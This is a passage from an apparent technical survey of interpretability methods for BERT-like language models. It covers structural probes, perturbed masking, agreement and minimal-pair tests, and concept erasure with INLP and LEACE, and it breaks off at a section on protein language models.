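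Control tasks remain in use. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy and state that high selectivity indicates that the network genuinely encodes the property. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because a selective probe may still rely on meaning or on a rule it learned from its labels.

Some recent papers design the control around the shortcut a probe is most likely to use in that experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among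 states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored above the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also tailors its control, replacing random tags with a probe that predicts how similar two words are in meaning, using only pairs with the same part of speech.

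*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the structural probe on three sets of controlled sentences and finds that it tends to link words merely because they are close together in the sentence, and that it handles deeply nested structures poorly. Intervening nouns and ungrammatical verb forms also reduce its accuracy, although in Hewitt's few examples from BERT the predicted distance between subject and verb stayed small even when the verb had the wrong form. Word predictability had no apparent effect. The probe still recovered links far more accurately than word order or the untransformed activations did. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) relies less on the probe's overall score. It trains a matrix B with 64 rows, then compares the predicted distance between corresponding words in different kinds of clause.

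The evidence supports the claim that tree distance can be decoded from BERT. One linear map recovers about four fifths of the links in newspaper sentences, and BERT's lead on nonsense sentences suggests that word meaning doesn't account for all of this. It is less certain how much is due to training. Hewitt and Manning's closest baseline to an untrained BERT was a random recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and the results from ELMo suggest that random mixing of context can account for a good part of what probes find.

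None of these controls shows whether BERT uses the trees when it fills in a missing word. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compared the accuracy of syntax probes with models' performance on behavioural tests of grammar, and found that probe accuracy did not explain performance. Testing whether BERT uses the trees requires an intervention, such as removing the decoded information. A more direct way to address the concern that the probe learned the grammar from its labels is to build the tree without training a probe, by masking words and measuring how the other words' activations change.

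## Grammar in BERT as measured by masking words

BERT learned by filling in missing words, so researchers can hide words from it and measure how much each one affects its guess of another. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used these measurements to build syntax trees without training a probe. Because no probe could have learned the grammar from labels, they attributed the grammar in the trees to BERT itself.

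### From masked words to a tree

The researcher first replaces one word, i, with the marker that stood for missing words in BERT's training, runs the network, and records the vector at that position. BERT's guess at the missing word depends on this vector. The researcher then masks a second word, j, as well, and records the vector at position i again. The impact of j on i is the distance between the two vectors:

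f(i, j) = ‖hᵢ(i masked) − hᵢ(i and j masked)‖

If word j doesn't matter for guessing the masked word i, masking j as well barely changes BERT's vector for i. Repeating this measurement for every pair of words fills a matrix. A run with both words masked can be used to measure the influence of each on the other, so a 20-word sentence takes 20 runs with one word masked and 190 with two, or 210 in total.

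Masking is less likely than ablation to push the activations outside their usual range. BERT was trained on text with roughly one token in eight masked, so a sentence with two masked words resembles its training inputs.

For the sentence "Dogs chase small cats", the matrix might look like this, with invented scores:

| Affected word | Impact of "dogs" | Impact of "chase" | Impact of "small" | Impact of "cats" |
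|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | – | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| chase | 5 | – | 2 | 7 |
| small | 1 | 2 | – | 5 |
| cats | 3 | 6 | 7 | – |

The conversion step treats a large impact of j on i as a sign that i depends on j. Wu and colleagues also gave the algorithm the word at the top of the tree, here "chase", which they took from human annotators. Each of the other words must then depend on one word. The highest-scoring choice is "chase" for "dogs", "cats" for "small", and "small" for "cats". But then "small" and "cats" would depend on each other, and neither would connect to the verb. The algorithm therefore chooses the tree with the highest total score. With "dogs" attached to "chase", attaching "cats" to "chase" and "small" to "cats" gives 6 + 5 + 6 = 17, while attaching "small" to "chase" and "cats" to "small" gives 6 + 2 + 7 = 15. The algorithm chooses the first tree, which is correct.

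There are 16 ways to link four words into a tree, and the algorithm always returns one of them. In this sentence, attaching each word to the next one would also have got "dogs" and "small" right without any measurement. The method's scores therefore mean little unless they are compared with baselines.

### How well the trees match

Wu and colleagues tested the smaller BERT on 7,422 short newspaper sentences and on 1,000 sentences of more varied length. The reference trees followed Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating grammatical links the same way across languages. The table gives the percentage of words that each method attached to the right word. All the methods received the correct top word of each tree.

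| Source of the tree | Short newspaper sentences | Varied sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Each word attached to the next | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Each word attached to the previous one | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| BERT, vector distance, no crossing links | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, change in probability, no crossing links | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| BERT, vector distance, crossing links allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 |

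The BERT with random weights is the untrained baseline that Hewitt and Manning's experiment lacked. It scores far below the trained network, so the pattern of impacts comes from training. Two other methods that train no probe give similar results. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020) extracts phrase structure from several language models and finds that they do substantially better than transformers with random weights. *Perturbation* (2026), which fine-tunes the model instead of hiding words, also reports that representations of word forms, word meanings and syntax emerge with training. Its method can show that a model distinguishes two senses of a word, but not how the activations encode the difference.

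BERT's best trees score only 9.1 and 6.7 points higher than trees that attach each word to the next. Wu and colleagues concluded that the links were mostly simple and local. If the direction of the links doesn't count, the lead on the varied sentences grows to 12.2 points (52.1% against 39.9%).

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the trees were useful for judging a reviewer's opinion of one aspect of a product or restaurant, such as the salads in a review by a diner who loved them but hated the fajitas. An existing network for this task gives more weight to words that are close to the aspect in a syntax tree. They ran it with BERT's trees and with trees from spaCy, a parser that follows a human-designed scheme. On laptop reviews, accuracy was 75.99% with BERT's trees and 76.08% with spaCy's. On restaurant reviews, it was 81.21% with BERT's and 80.98% with spaCy's.

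This is weak evidence that BERT's trees are as good as human ones, because the task evidently depends little on the quality of the tree. On the restaurant reviews, simple chains of neighbouring words reached 80.82%, and a version that used only the distance between words in the sentence reached 81.12%. On another measure of accuracy for the same reviews, the chains beat spaCy. The laptop reviews are slightly more informative, because both kinds of tree beat the chains there by about 1.6 points.

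### Choices in a method without parameters

Wu and colleagues call their method parameter-free, and nothing in it learns from labels, but the researcher still has to choose how to measure distance, which layer to take the vectors from and how to build the tree. In the table above, only one of the three combinations beats the next-word baseline on the varied sentences. Wu and colleagues adopted vector distance as their standard after seeing that it matched the annotated trees better, so the annotations influenced the choice of method, though not any weights.

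The conversion step matters even more for phrase structure. A constituency tree groups words into phrases within phrases, such as "the cat" inside "chased the cat". Wu and colleagues built these trees with MART, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the sentence so that words within a part have a high impact on each other and words in different parts have a low one. After each split, MART groups the word at the splitting point with everything to its right. English phrases also tend to nest towards the right, so MART favours English-looking trees even without information from BERT.

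Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured the bias by giving MART random scores. They used F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the method finds. On English, MART scored 26.1 with random input, against 18.3 for random trees. When they reversed the word order of every sentence, so that the phrases nested to the left, the score fell to 15.4. On German, where the annotated trees lean left, MART scored 9.0 with random input, about half the 17.0 for random trees.

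Li and colleagues also trained one BERT on ordinary English and another on reversed English. With impacts from these networks, MART scored 35.8 on the ordinary sentences and 19.5 on the reversed ones. BERT added about 10 points to the random-input score for ordinary English and 4 for reversed English. Trees that always branch to the right also score 35.8 on the ordinary sentences. These networks were trained on far less text than Google's BERT, so their scores probably understate what the method can do, but that doesn't affect the results with random input.

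Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, reexamined the phrase-structure results with the original BERT. They replaced BERT's vectors with random ones, and then with Roark-Hollingshead distances computed from the correct tree. For each pair of neighbouring words, this distance is the height in the tree of the smallest phrase containing both. Niu and colleagues prove that the sequence of these distances determines the whole tree except its labels, if every phrase has two parts.

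| Source of the phrases | Short sentences, F1 | Full newspaper test set, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always branching left | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| Always branching right | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| MART with random vectors | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| MART with BERT | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| MART with distances from the correct tree | 67.0 | 50.1 |

BERT's lead over right-branching trees is 1.3 points on the short sentences and 2.3 on the full test set. Niu and colleagues found that BERT's trees agree more with right-branching trees than with the linguists' trees, scoring 78.6 compared with 58.0 on the short sentences and 56.1 compared with 42.1 on the full set. BERT's lead also doesn't hold for every kind of phrase. In Wu and colleagues' own figures for the full set, BERT found 44.6% of noun phrases compared with 25.0% for right-branching trees, but only 47.0% of verb phrases compared with 71.8%.

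In the last row of the table, MART reaches only 50.1 on the full set even though its input determines the correct tree. A low score for BERT can therefore be partly due to the conversion step. BERT's score is about three fifths of the way from the random-vector score to 50.1.

Niu and colleagues also tested the impacts directly. Neighbouring words that share a small phrase should affect each other more than neighbours on either side of a major break, so impact should fall as Roark-Hollingshead distance rises. They expected a strong negative correlation but found weak positive ones, averaging about 0.26 when they added the impacts in both directions. This result is a serious problem for the idea behind MART. However, the test covers only neighbouring words, and Niu and colleagues did not re-examine the dependency trees, where BERT's lead over the baseline was larger.

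They then returned to a trained probe, a network that writes out the parse tree of a sentence. Its inputs were BERT's vectors, Roark-Hollingshead distances and parts of speech, in various combinations. They concluded that BERT contains important syntactic information, though not enough to reproduce syntax in full. The first half of this conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because adding BERT's vectors to distances and parts of speech lowered the share of trees the probe got exactly right, labels included, from 5.3% to 4.7%. In a separate test, replacing BERT's vectors with noise after training reduced exact matches from 5.7% to 0.3%. This shows that the trained probe relied on BERT, but a probe trained without BERT might have done as well.

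### A different grammar or no grammar

Wu and colleagues explained the low scores by saying that they had not given BERT any human-designed syntax as a target, so there was no reason to expect its trees to match one. They wrote that they had found "the 'natural' syntax inherent in BERT", and they considered the agreement with linguists' trees only a lower limit on what BERT had learned.

A weakness of trained probes is that their labels presuppose a linguistic theory. In "It closed on Sunday", Universal Dependencies attaches "Sunday" to "closed" and "on" to "Sunday". BERT's tree attaches "on" to "closed" and "Sunday" to "on", as at least one other established scheme does. Neither analysis is wrong, but a score based on Universal Dependencies counts both of BERT's attachments as errors. If the score ignores direction, only the link between "on" and "Sunday" counts as correct. Under a score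 designed to avoid penalising such differences, BERT's trees reached 69.6 and the next-word baseline 41.2. A probe trained on Universal Dependencies would not have revealed the alternative analysis, because its training pushes it towards the annotators' choice.

Perturbed masking measures impacts without relying on a theory of grammar, but researchers do rely on one when they convert the impacts into a syntax tree and when they score the result. The conversion requires every word except one to depend on exactly one other word.

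Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, compared the trees from perturbed masking with Universal Dependencies for English. The different treatment of "on Sunday" has a counterpart in linguistic theory, but several of the major differences do not. Buder-Gröndahl therefore questions whether human grammar is the right model for interpreting BERT at all.

Perhaps the method measures something other than grammar. "Paris" makes "France" more likely later in a sentence whether or not any grammatical link connects them, so masking "Paris" should affect the prediction of "France". Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, studied how far such statistical ties coincide with grammatical ones. They masked words in the same way as Wu and colleagues but compared the probabilities of the original word:

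CPMI(i, j) = log [ p(wordᵢ | all other words) / p(wordᵢ | all other words except j) ]

Wu and colleagues' probability version subtracts a word's probability when j is masked from its probability when j is revealed. This can rank pairs of words differently from the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose revealing j raises the probability of one word from 0.05 to 0.20 and of another from 0.75 to 0.90. The difference is 0.15 for both, but the logarithm of the ratio is 2 bits for the first word and 0.26 bits for the second.

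On newspaper text, Hoover and colleagues' trees contained 46% of the correct links for the smaller BERT and 47% for the larger one, ignoring direction. Trees that simply linked neighbouring words contained 49%, and random trees 22%. But the smaller BERT's trees also had links between words further apart, and 27% of those were correct, compared with 8% in random trees.

They tried two ways of bringing grammar out more clearly. First, they measured how words affect the prediction of each other's part of speech, in case word meaning was obscuring syntax, but this gave no overall improvement. Second, they used a recurrent network whose training had included reconstructing linguists' syntax trees. The trees recovered from this network scored 45%, while those from the same design without that training scored 44%. If the extra training taught the network some syntax, the masking measure did not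 detect it. That network was small and predicted each word only from the words before it, so the result may not apply to BERT.

The structural probe recovered about 80% of links from the smaller BERT, on newspaper text where linking neighbouring words scored 49%. Part of the gap between the probe's results and those from masking may be due to what the probe learned from its labels. But masking can also miss links for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) notes that when a researcher masks a French noun, the article still shows whether it was singular or plural. Masking either word alone may therefore do little to change BERT's prediction of an adjective that must agree with the noun, even if BERT relies on whether the noun is singular or plural. This is the same overdetermination as in the "or" network.

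The choice of measure may explain why Wu and colleagues beat their baseline more clearly than Hoover and colleagues did. A vector reflects everything BERT might guess at a position, whereas the probability measure uses only the word that actually appears there. Overall, the evidence favours the view that masking measures a mixture of grammatical and other ties between words. To show that BERT has a different grammar of its own, researchers would need to find the same unorthodox trees with different distance functions and algorithms, and then use them to predict something about BERT's output. Disagreement with linguists' trees isn't evidence for such a grammar, because a method that measured nothing would also disagree with them.

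### Agreement and minimal pairs

Behavioural tests check whether a model chooses the grammatical form of a word, so they need neither a probe nor a syntax tree. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) introduced the best-known one in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the closer noun "cabinet", which they call an attractor. A model that links only neighbouring words will get such sentences wrong.

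Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. One LSTM, trained with labels to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural, was wrong in only 0.83% of cases. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a network given only the sentence's common nouns was wrong in just 4.2%. With four attractors (nouns that differ in number from the subject) before the verb, the first network's error rate rose to 17.6%. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences, and they concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to teach agreement.

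Later results overturned that conclusion. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes LSTMs that were trained only to predict the next word but still chose the right form with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They did poorly on rarer constructions, such as "The farmer that the parents love swims".

*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) adapted the tests to BERT by masking the verb and comparing BERT's scores for the singular and plural forms. On sentences from Wikipedia, the smaller BERT was right 96% or 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so it may have seen some of these sentences before. Goldberg therefore also used sentences in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the original ones, and accuracy fell to 83%. A third set contained sentences that researchers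 wrote to test particular structures. The table gives some of the results, as percentages correct.

| Position of the verb | BERT, smaller version | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| After a prepositional phrase | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| After a relative clause such as "that the guard hates" | 89 | 50 | 85 |
| Inside such a relative clause | 95 | 84 | 78 |
| Inside a clause that completes another verb | 83 | 99 | 93 |

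BERT had more training text than the LSTM and could use the words after the verb, so the comparison favours BERT. Goldberg also left out some of the original sentences, so BERT's scores are not strictly comparable with the human scores either. Still, BERT's results in two rows of the table rule out the simplest shortcuts. In "The game that the guard hates is bad", "is" must agree with the first noun and "hates" with the second. When one noun is singular and the other plural, a model that always matched the first noun would get "hates" wrong, and one that always matched the nearest noun would get "is" wrong. BERT does well on both verbs. *Does BERT agree?* extends the tests to more languages and other kinds of agreement. BERT still does well, though its accuracy is slightly lower when the words are further apart or there are more distracting nouns.

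Agreement is a small part of grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covers twelve areas of grammar, including pronouns, quantifiers and the formation of questions. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is acceptable. For example, "Which bikes is John fixing?" is acceptable and "Which is John fixing bikes?" is not. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

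Warstadt and colleagues did not test BERT, but they tested GPT-2, another transformer trained only on text. GPT-2 was correct on 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual people and 50% for guessing. It reached 99.6% on the agreement of words like "themselves", but only 70.6% on restrictions on where questions can take a word from. A simple model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2% overall and 79.5% on irregular verb forms, so some of the sets require little knowledge of sentence structure. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the sentences, which were generated from templates, often have implausible meanings and little variety in structure. Implausibility affects both sentences of a pair equally, but the lack of variety limits how far a good score generalises.

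### Where the three kinds of evidence agree

Trained probes, masking and behavioural tests all indicate that BERT learned more about the relations between words than which ones are neighbours. The structural probe did far better than a baseline that links each word to the next. The links that masking drew between distant words were correct more than three times as often as those in random trees, and BERT usually picked the right verb form despite attractors. BERT gained this knowledge through its original training objective, without grammatical labels. Scores on both the probes and the behavioural tests fell when nonsense replaced ordinary words, which indicates that meaning also plays a part.

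Probes, behavioural tests and masking give different estimates of how much grammar BERT has learned. Probes suggest that most of a sentence's tree is present in the activations, and behavioural tests put BERT close to people on many kinds of agreement, but masking produces trees that are only modestly better than chains. High behavioural scores don't resolve the difference, because choosing a verb form requires finding only the verb's subject, not the rest of the tree. The behavioural tests show that BERT's output depends on which noun is the subject, which neither the probes nor the masking trees could establish, but they can't show whether BERT finds the subject by using the tree distances that a probe decodes.

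## Parts of speech and the test of removing them

Ablation can test whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes decode. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes to locate this information, deleted what the probes found, and measured how BERT's word predictions changed. They focused most closely on part of speech, meaning a word's class, such as noun, verb or determiner ("the" or "a").

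Amnesic probing therefore combines a trained probe with an influence measure. It deletes the information that the probe identifies, so the result is misleading if the probe has identified the wrong information.

### Decodable properties that the task does not need

The best reason to look beyond a probe's accuracy comes from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, which made tense useless for the task. A probe for tense still scored 82.8% on the resulting network, compared with 82.9% on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing scores 50%. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

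An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The probe did equally well whether or not tense could have helped the network, so its accuracy is no evidence that a network uses tense. The network trained on ordinary data may not use it either.

Much of the information about tense came from word vectors pretrained on general text. When Ravichander and her colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on a network trained on the full data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Again, restricting the training data to the past tense made little difference (63.1% compared with 63.8%).

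They also made an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the activations with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. The network need not have learned to record the c during training, since the c was already in the input and the objective created no strong pressure to discard it.

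*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses, and testing them by intervening on the network.

### Iterative projection

To delete what a linear probe has found, Elazar and colleagues used projection. If the probe scores an activation vector h by its position along a direction w, the projection is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

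This subtracts the part of h that lies along w. The score w·h′ is then 0 for every input, so the probe can no longer distinguish between inputs. A probe with several labels has a matrix W with one row per label, and the formula becomes h′ = (I − W⁺W)h, which makes all the probe's scores 0. Here I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W.

One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually predict the property from other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on h′, projected out that probe's directions as well, and repeated this until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then fed the resulting representation to BERT's word-prediction layer.

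Deleting any large part of the activations can harm a network, so the experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second gave the correct part-of-speech labels back to the network and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of part-of-speech information is enough to explain the damage.

The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, as percentages except for the number of directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

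| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities, such as people and places | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
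| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the start and end of phrases more accurately than the type of dependency link, but removing phrase boundaries did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because there are only six properties and the procedure removed far more directions for some than for others. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because of this uneven removal. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, but it concerns only BERT's last step. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

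In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was close to copying. Elazar and colleagues repeated it with the words masked, as in BERT's training. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3% when they removed the directions that distinguish the 12 parts of speech, and to 54.6% when they removed the same number of random directions. For dependency links, the procedure removed everything. Accuracy was 4.7% with either kind of removal, so the test was uninformative.

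The errors are better evidence than the overall drop in accuracy. After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT's accuracy on masked conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one sentence it predicted "rotate" instead of "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. One would expect these mistakes from a model that lacks information about which class of word belongs in a gap, so they come close to meeting Harding's requirement that the output get worse in the expected way.

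The second control is less convincing in the masked experiment. Restoring the labels for the 12 parts of speech raised accuracy to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%. The labels gave BERT the part of speech of the masked word, which it may not have encoded before, so the recovery may partly reflect new information.

Later layers can recover a property that has been removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 5.7 to 12.7 points of their usual accuracy. INLP removes only information that a linear probe can detect, and the next layers can convert what remains back into a linear form. The network may therefore still use a property even if removing it from an early layer does not affect the output.

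### When the probe deletes the wrong information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma object in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe trained to find one property also picks up others that correlate with it. They imagine a classifier that predicts which of two professions a person has from a vector with two entries, one for profession and one for gender. The classifier uses only the sign of the profession entry, so it ignores gender.

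An ideal probe for gender would have the direction (0, 1), and projecting it out would leave the predictions unchanged. But if gender and profession correlate in the training data, the probe might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). With invented numbers, take two people of the same profession but different genders:

| Person | Before projection | After projection | Sign of the profession entry |
|---|---|---|---|
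| First | (1, 3) | (−0.8, 0.6) | changes from + to − |
| Second | (1, −3) | (2.08, −1.56) | stays + |

The classifier now gives the two people different professions because of their genders. A researcher would see its accuracy fall and conclude that the classifier had been using gender, but the projection introduced that dependence. A second round of projection would delete the only direction left, and all information about profession with it.

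Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the gender entry alone separates the two groups perfectly. Their proof assumes a probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between the groups. This is realistic, since Elazar and colleagues used linear support vector machines, which aim for a wide gap. If profession helps to separate the people nearest the boundary, giving it some weight widens the gap.

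They then tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use a particular property. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property was whether the sentence contained a negation such as "never". Whenever negation correlated with the right answer in the data given to INLP, the procedure eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Stopping INLP earlier did not solve the problem, because on an artificial dataset the partly altered classifier depended on the unwanted property more than before.

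The random-direction control doesn't address this objection. Random directions seldom line up with the information a network uses, whereas the probe's direction partly lines up with it because of the correlation. The problem is especially serious for part of speech in BERT, because a word's identity nearly determines its part of speech, so deleting one is likely to delete some of the other.

### Exact linear erasure

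One reply to Kumar and colleagues is to remove less from the activations. *LEACE* (2023) presents a formula for removing a property in a single step, without training a probe. The formula rests on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every label. For the usual training losses, a linear probe does at least as well on the averages as on the individual vectors. If the averages are identical, the probe's output on them is the same for every label, so it can't beat a constant guess.

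The formula is

h′ = h − A⁺PA(h − μ)

where μ is the average of all the activation vectors. The matrix A rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from h makes the averages equal. Among all the linear edits that achieve this, the formula makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

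Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly after each removal. Before any removal, it predicted 94.1% correctly.

| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
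|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In this rerun, INLP needed 779 projections for dependency links and 765 for the 45 parts of speech, although BERT's vectors have only 768 entries. Random removal did more damage than removing the property, so those two tests failed. LEACE needed only 41 and 45 projections, respectively, and did much more damage than random removal. BERT's word-prediction layer therefore seems to depend on information related to part of speech, but much less than the original experiment suggested. For the 45 classes, the loss is 23 points instead of 82.

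The size of the loss still depends on the method. Mean projection, a simpler technique that removes the directions separating each label's average from the others, lowered accuracy to 65.4% for the 45 classes. Linear probes had little or no success after either method.

Exact erasure does not solve the problem of correlated information. The theorem requires every entry of h′ to be uncorrelated with the labels, and Barez and colleagues point out that word frequency correlates with part of speech. If one activation records how common a word is, LEACE has to change it, even if BERT uses frequency and does not use part of speech. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that BERT depends on something linearly related to part of speech, which may not be part of speech itself.

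Erasure can also leave usable information behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes removing a property overall from removing it within each class of the network's task. For example, an activation might be high for plural nouns and singular verbs, and low for singular nouns and plural verbs. Its average can be the same for singular and plural words, so LEACE would leave it unchanged. But a network that also represents whether the word is a noun could use the activation to distinguish singular from plural perfectly. For deep networks, *LEACE* proposes erasing the property at each layer in turn, which stops later layers from restoring it in linear form.

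### Measuring the quality of an intervention

Another reply is to study a property whose proper role is already known. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) looks for the encodings of singular and plural that a model uses to make a verb agree with its subject, rather than any encoding a probe can find. Intervening on the subject's number therefore has a predictable effect on the verb.

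Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used the same task to evaluate the interventions themselves. They trained separate "validation probes" on BERT to score each intervention from 0 to 1 on completeness and selectivity. Completeness measures whether the intervention changed the subject's number as intended, and selectivity measures whether it left the number of a nearby distracting noun unchanged. This selectivity is a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's.

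At the final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. After a complete removal, the validation probe should assign 50% each to singular and plural. A completeness score of 0.33 means the probe still gives one answer a probability of about 83%. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activations to the opposite side of the boundary, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. With most settings, it made BERT predict the wrong verb form almost every time.

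Canby and colleagues suggest that removal is flawed in principle, because every English noun is singular or plural, so the altered activations correspond to no possible sentence. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, which may explain some of the low scores, but neither was the rest of BERT. Activation patching, which researchers have used on models that do arithmetic, avoids this problem by taking the replacement activations from a real input.

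It is less clear which interventions are best. The 2024 version found nonlinear interventions more reliable in layers 1 to 9 and the linear intervention AlterRep more reliable in the last three. But the abstract of the published version, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025), reports that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, do without a probe for the intervention. To change "is" to "are" after "The key", they repeatedly adjust the activations in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is":

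h ← h + α ∇ₕ(s_are − s_is)

Here α sets the size of each step and ∇ₕ is the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to each activation. The result is still graded with validation probes. On the agreement sentences, this method's harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity in Llama-3-8B was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was 0.89, compared with 0.49 for AlterRep.

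The method chooses its direction to change the verb, so the change is not evidence that the model uses number. The useful evidence comes from the validation probes, which usually classify the subject as plural after the adjustment. The information that affects the verb therefore overlaps with the information that a probe decodes.

### Effects and missing effects

Even when deleting a probe's direction changes a model's output, the parts of the activations that the probe relies on most may not be the parts that affect the output most. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that deleting one probe's entire direction changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The researchers also divided the activations into 16,384 features, directions found by a separately trained network. Deleting the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements, compared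 with 12.1% for 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and the output's sensitivity to them, and 0.7% for random features.

The lack of an effect is harder to interpret. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* describes a probe that was at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of BAGEL, a model that processes images and text. Intervening along one or several directions had no selective effect on the output. BAGEL may not use the information the probe detected, or it may use it in a form those directions don't capture, or have a second copy elsewhere.

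Removal also can't establish whether a property came from training, because an untrained network makes no sensible word predictions for a removal to spoil.

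## Contacts between amino acids in protein models

Researchers judge BERT against syntax trees drawn by linguists, who disagree about some of the links and have no way to measure them. Protein models offer a better test, because researchers look in them for information about which parts of a protein touch, and a laboratory can measure that.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists call each unit of the chain a residue and write the chain as a string of letters. The chain folds, so residues a hundred positions apart may end up side by side. By a common definition, two residues are in contact if particular atoms in them lie within 8 ångströms (8 ten-millionths of a millimetre) of each other.

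If a mutation changes one of two residues in contact, the protein may fold badly unless the other residue changes to compensate. Residues in contact therefore tend to vary together across a family of related proteins, which biologists call coevolution. The classical way to predict contacts is to align thousands of related sequences and look for columns that vary together. But two columns may vary together only because each depends on a third, so researchers fit a Potts model, which gives every pair of positions a 20 by 20 table of couplings and separates direct dependencies from indirect ones.

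ESM-2, from 2022, is a family of transformers trained much as BERT was, but on protein sequences, with the task of filling in masked residues. The models take one sequence at a time as input, without an alignment, and were trained without structures.

### The contact head

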